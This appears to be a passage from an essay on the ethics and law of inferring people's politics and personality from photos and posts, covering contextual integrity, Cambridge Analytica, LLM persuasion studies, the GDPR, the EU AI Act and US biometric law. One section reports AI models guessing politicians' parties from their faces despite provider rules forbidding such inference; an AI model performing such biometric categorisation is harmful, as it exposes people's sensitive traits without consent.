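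The hardest case for the argument that inferring a trait without consent violates privacy is a human who makes the same guess as a program. A canvasser who sees Walter Dunn's pickup truck and feed company cap and guesses that he is conservative has inferred his politics without his consent. Few people would say that she has wronged him. Basu (2019), in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if the believer never acts on it, but her main examples concern race, not party. Most defenders of the argument would do better to claim only that collecting guesses systematically is wrong. The canvasser guesses at forty doors and forgets most of them by evening, while a program can score every profile in a country, store the results and sell them. On this view, a party that recorded its canvassers' guesses in a database would be doing much the same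 thing as the program.

### Norms, reasons and knowledge

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the canvasser and the database differ. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy means an appropriate flow of information, and that what is appropriate depends on the setting. Judging a flow involves asking who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A doctor may share a patient's diagnosis in confidence with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. By the same test, a campaign that uses dating-site photos to sort voters takes those photos out of the setting in which their owners shared them, even if anyone could see them.

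Inference fits this theory a little awkwardly, because the company creates the inferred fact instead of receiving it from someone. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) address part of the difficulty by pointing out that a few people's disclosures can expose everyone else. Kosinski, for example, trained his regression on dating-site users who had stated their politics, and anyone can now apply the same method to users who had not. Asking each person for consent to the use of their own data doesn't prevent this.

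In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) propose controlling the inference itself. Their right would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used for important decisions. A company would first have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could challenge the result afterwards. A firm that screened applicants by predicted conscientiousness would have trouble meeting each requirement. The face is a doubtful basis, and a correlation of about 0.35 is weak evidence of reliability. The proposal handles false guesses better than the simple argument does, but it is less useful against an accurate guess that somebody makes out of curiosity.

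Others would say that a weak guess does not affect privacy at all. Blaauw (2013), in *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, treats privacy as what other people do not know about a person. Knowledge requires more than a hunch, so someone who raises the odds that Dunn is conservative from 50% to 66% has not learned his politics. The statisticians' definition of attribute disclosure leads to the same result because it requires great precision.

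This seems correct for a single weak guess. It is a poor defence of a large collection of guesses, because the owner can choose to act on only the highest-scoring ones. It also doesn't extend to stronger inferences. When GPT-4 read Reddit comments that contained a clue to the writer's location, its first guess was right 86% of the time, which seems too accurate to call a hunch.

### Harm at different levels of accuracy

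An inference that is too weak to judge one person can still be useful to someone who deals with millions. Suppose a campaign has 100,000 leaflets for conservatives in a population split evenly between liberals and conservatives. If it posts them at random, about 50,000 reach conservatives. If it posts them only to people whom software labels conservative, and 66% of those labels are right, 66,000 reach conservatives. The campaign reaches 16,000 more conservatives, and each mistake wastes one leaflet.

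The harm is distributed differently when an employer uses the same software to avoid hiring liberals. The software misses about a third of the liberals and wrongly rejects about a third of the conservatives. The employer may barely notice, since other applicants fill the jobs, but each rejected person loses a chance of work.

Greater accuracy therefore increases some harms and reduces others. A more accurate method exposes more secrets, but it also leads to fewer people being treated wrongly because of a mistaken inference. In the earlier example of a view held by one person in ten, most of the people flagged did not hold it, so a police force that questioned them all would do more harm to people who did not hold the view than to those who did. Fear may hardly depend on accuracy, since people who believe that cameras can detect their politics may stay away from a rally even if the belief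 is false.

### Cambridge Analytica and personality-based persuasion

The best-known attempt to profit from inferred traits began in 2014, when Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University (not the Kogan who studied LinkedIn photos), offered Facebook users a personality test through an app. Roughly 300,000 people installed it. Facebook then let apps collect data about users' friends too, and it later estimated that the app had obtained data on up to 87 million people. Kogan's firm used Likes to predict personality and supplied scores to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for US Republican campaigns. The consultancy closed after newspapers reported this in 2018. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for privacy violations.

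Nobody has shown that the scores changed an election. The ICO investigated the company and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard. Its models had some success on people in their training data, but were probably much less accurate on new people. The ICO also found signs that staff doubted the company's advertising. Tens of millions of people still had their data taken for a purpose they knew nothing about, which is a clear breach of contextual integrity even if the predictions were bad and had no effect on an election.

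*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, a 2017 study by Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell, provides better evidence on persuasion. They showed Facebook advertisements to people whose Likes suggested, for example, that they were extraverted or introverted. In one campaign for a beauty retailer, advertisements that matched the viewer's predicted personality led to about 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people but produced only 390 purchases. If matched and mismatched advertisements reached equal numbers, matching produced about 78 extra sales among the more than 1.5 million people who saw matched advertisements.

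Even that figure may be wrong. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) point out in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* that Facebook's software chose who saw each advertisement, favouring people likely to respond. The groups were therefore not random, and some of the difference between them may come from this selection.

Experiments with language models have tested political messages under better control, with mixed results:

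- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write messages fitted to the age, party and other details of more than 8,000 people. The fitted messages were no more persuasive overall than the best general one.
- Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without those facts it did about as well as people.
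- Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion, far less than training or instructing the models to persuade.

These experiments mostly used facts people had stated about themselves. Guesses from a face or a set of posts would contain errors, so messages based on them should work less well. The largest study suggests that a campaign would gain more from a better argument than from knowing who is neurotic. But a sender with a very large audience might value a gain of even half a percentage point. A chatbot that people talk to every day can also learn more about them than these experiments supplied.

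### When a record counts as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a photo or caption only if it is personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, a person is identifiable if the holder of the data or someone else is reasonably likely to use some means of identifying them, including singling them out. How likely that is depends on cost, time and available technology. An AI agent that can do hours of searching for a few dollars therefore turns some records into personal data.

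The Court of Justice applied this test in 2016 in the case of Patrick Breyer, a German politician who objected to government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The government could not identify a visitor from an address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. The court held (C-582/14) that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had legal means of obtaining the provider's information that were reasonably likely to be used. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* describes this test as relative and context-driven.

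A more recent case followed the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced their identities with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the writers it would. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) makes three points relevant to inference. First, personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who hold them, so a regulator can decide that a comment relates to its author without examining its content or effects. Second, coded data are not always personal data for every recipient, because a recipient may have no real way of identifying the writers. Third, the board's duty to inform the writers depended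 on whether the board itself could identify them when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could do so later.

*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) places the judgment in the same line as Breyer's case. The judgment's approach is close to the ICO's, which asks whose hands the data is in. If a forum removes Dunn's name from his posts and sells them to a research firm, the posts may be anonymous to the firm while the forum still has to tell Dunn about the sale.

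### When a guess about politics is sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR bars organisations from processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, but they do not include personality.

Two judgments extended the article to inferred facts. The first (C-184/20, from 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the court held that publishing it was processing of sensitive data, even though the declaration never mentioned orientation. The second (C-252/21, from 2023) concerned Meta, which recorded its users' visits to other websites and apps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains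 that processing counts as processing of sensitive data if it allows sensitive information to be revealed. The court added that it makes no difference whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

That last point applies to false guesses too, so a company that stores "probably conservative" next to Dunn's name can hardly escape Article 9 by showing that its software is often wrong. In 2024 the court went further (C-21/23) and held that orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data even though the customer may be buying for somebody else, because a certain degree of probability that the medicines are for the customer is enough.

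The court has not said how probable an inference must be for a photo to count as political data. Almost every portrait allows a guess about politics that is slightly better than chance, so if that were enough, almost every portrait would be political data. A more sensible reading, which a court would probably adopt, is that a photo becomes political data when somebody processes it in order to guess politics. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Data Protection Board has said that inferences about sensitive characteristics may be special-category data.

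There is also an exception for data that people have manifestly made public. A man who posts a selfie has made his face public, but it does not follow that he has made public the politics someone might infer from it. A company that relied on this exception to infer his politics would be using the same argument that Rumbold and Wilson reject.

### The ban on reading politics from bodies

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by banning one kind of inference even when the person consents. Article 5(1)(g) bans selling, putting into service or using "biometric categorisation systems" that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, or political, religious or philosophical views. A company that breaches the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

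The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* include an example very close to Kosinski's study. The ban covers a system that analyses the faces in photos people have uploaded to a social media platform, assigns each person a political orientation and sends them matching political messages. A company could not avoid the ban by calling the sorting a minor part of its advertising service, because the exception for minor features also requires the sorting to be strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A filter that lets a shopper try on glasses can qualify for this exception.

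Accuracy again doesn't affect whether a system is prohibited. The European Commission describes a prohibited system as one that "claims to be capable" of deducing someone's religion from a face or tattoos, so a vendor breaks the law even if the software doesn't work. This suits critics who think the whole practice is pseudoscience.

The ban has large gaps, however. It does not cover sorting people by clothes, accessories such as a headscarf or a cross, or social media activity. This article stops a company from guessing Dunn's politics from his jaw, but not from his cap or his posts. Language models were somewhat better at telling Republicans from Democrats by their writing than Kosinski's regression was by their faces, so the ban leaves out the stronger method, though the GDPR still applies to both. Article 5(1)(g) also exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data and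 categorising such data in law enforcement. The AI Act as a whole does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, which could include those of a secret police force, the user people fear most.

### Personality under the AI Act

Personality is not among the traits listed in Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act, so a company may sell software that scores a face for conscientiousness without breaking that rule. Other parts of the Act mention personality, but each covers only some uses.

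Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, including scores based on "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics" that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. This seems to cover an employer who rejects applicants because of personality scores from their dating-site photos. But the ban applies only to evaluation over a certain period of time, which the European Commission takes to exclude a one-time rating from one specific context. A hiring score based on a single LinkedIn photo may well fall outside the ban.

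Such a product would still count as high-risk, because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview puts AI tools for employment in that class, along with some biometric categorisation. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The GDPR also limits decisions made solely by software. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision, even when a different organisation makes the final choice. A firm that sold personality scores to employers therefore could not always shift responsibility to its customers.

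### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the wording of Article 5(1)(g) did not change. Legislators added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which apply from December 2026.

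According to the National Law Review, the obligations for high-risk systems used in employment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, so a company that screens applicants by face has 16 more months before they apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also allows more organisations to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. An employer could, where strictly necessary, use data about applicants' politics to test whether its software disadvantages conservatives, but would have to delete the data once it had corrected the bias.

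The part of the package on the GDPR is not yet law. The Commission wanted to amend the definition of personal data so that information that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments rejected this in October 2026 and chose to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not settled its position at that point, and it and the governments must agree before the law can change.

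### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, and state biometric laws mostly protect identity. The strictest, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, though a 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same company. The law excludes photographs themselves and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour.

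The law also does not specifically regulate guessing someone's politics. A company that computes a face descriptor without consent to guess how someone votes may break the law by computing the descriptor, but not by making the guess. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law covers only data capable of identifying a person, and that the numbers Meta had computed from the faces of people without accounts could not identify them. A descriptor that no longer identifies a person but still reveals their traits, like those described in the last section, might therefore fall outside the law.

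Texas also requires consent to collect face geometry for commercial purposes, but only its attorney general can sue. Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle such a case. Illinois employers must get consent before they let AI analyse a video job interview, and Maryland employers need a signed waiver before they create a facial template of an applicant during an interview.

California comes closest to regulating the inference. Its privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, psychological trends or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see these inferences, even if the business drew them from public sources. If Dunn lived there, he could find out whether a large data broker had labelled him conservative and neurotic. He would have fewer rights over the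 political label than in Europe, because California's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions.

### Rules set by AI companies

Providers of AI models have their own rules, which apply in every country where they operate. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid classifying individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and give inferring sensitive attributes as an example. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids using biometric categorisation to infer much the same traits as the AI Act lists. Google's policy on generative AI forbids using personal data or biometrics without the consent the law requires. OpenAI's rule is the broadest, since it could cover personality as well as politics.

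A usage rule restrains a customer only if the company notices the violation or the model refuses the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the party of 100 members of Congress from their faces when a blogger asked, and GPT-5 chose the more competent-looking job candidate in almost every pair. Some of these requests may have been allowed as research, but the responses show that the models do not reliably refuse. A company that runs an open model on its own computers also avoids monitoring by the developer. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids inferring sensitive information about people without the legal right to do so, but Meta cannot see how the models are used on other people's computers. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL under a standard open-source licence without that condition.

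### The rules applied to Dunn's five records

Suppose Dunn lives in the EU and a company obtains one of the five records, without his name. For comparison, the last column assumes he lives in Illinois.

| Form | Personal data under the GDPR? | Does Article 5(1)(g) ban a guess at his politics? | Does the Illinois law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full photo | Yes | From his face, yes; from the truck, cap or church, no | To a scan of his face, not to the photo |
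| Thumbnail | Only if someone could realistically identify him | Yes, if it is personal data and the software uses his face | To a scan, if it could identify him |
| Face descriptor | Yes, if the company has a realistic way to match it | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if it can identify him |
| Caption | Yes, if a search could lead to him | From the truck and cap, no; from his age and beard, unclear | No |
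| Three tags | Rarely | No | No |

The conditions in the second and third columns are connected, because the AI Act defines biometric data as a kind of personal data. If an anonymiser replaced Dunn's face so thoroughly that nobody could identify him, software could lawfully guess the politics of the man in the picture. The guess would not be linked to Dunn, so it would do him little harm unless somebody later worked out who he was.

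Once the company attaches a guess to Dunn's name or account, the guess is personal data, whichever record it came from. If it concerns his politics, it is probably special-category data too. But the GDPR and the AI Act's duties for users both exempt purely personal activity, so Dunn's neighbour may ask a chatbot what Dunn's politics are and keep the answer to himself.

### Whether to publish such research

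Kosinski defends his studies as a warning. He argues that companies and governments already have the photographs, the recognition software and a motive to use them, and that people cannot protect themselves against a threat they have never heard of. He and Wang gave the same reason for publishing their work on sexual orientation, and said they had not built a new tool. The AI Act does not restrict such studies, because it exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

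Critics reply that publishing such a warning also promotes the technology. When the study of gay faces appeared in 2017, two American gay rights organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called it junk science and said that it could endanger people. A government that wanted to persecute gay men could use even inaccurate software, as long as it could call the software scientific. Andrews, Smart and Birhane object that such studies revive physiognomy by making it look like modern research. In 2020, more than 1,000 researchers and others signed a letter asking Springer not to publish a paper that claimed to predict criminality from faces. Springer said that it had already rejected the paper.

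The two sides disagree mainly about what makes the danger worse. Kosinski is right that his paper taught a capable attacker very little, since the recognition network was public and the regression is a standard textbook method. The critics' point about credibility is harder to answer, because a vendor can quote "72% accuracy" from a respectable journal without explaining that the figure applies to pairs of people, not individuals.

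How researchers report a result therefore matters almost as much as whether they publish it. A paper could still warn the public if its summary gave the accuracy for individuals next to the accuracy of a guess from age and sex alone. It could also leave out the fitted weights, because publishing them would spare a buyer the one expensive step, collecting a million photographs of people who have stated their politics.
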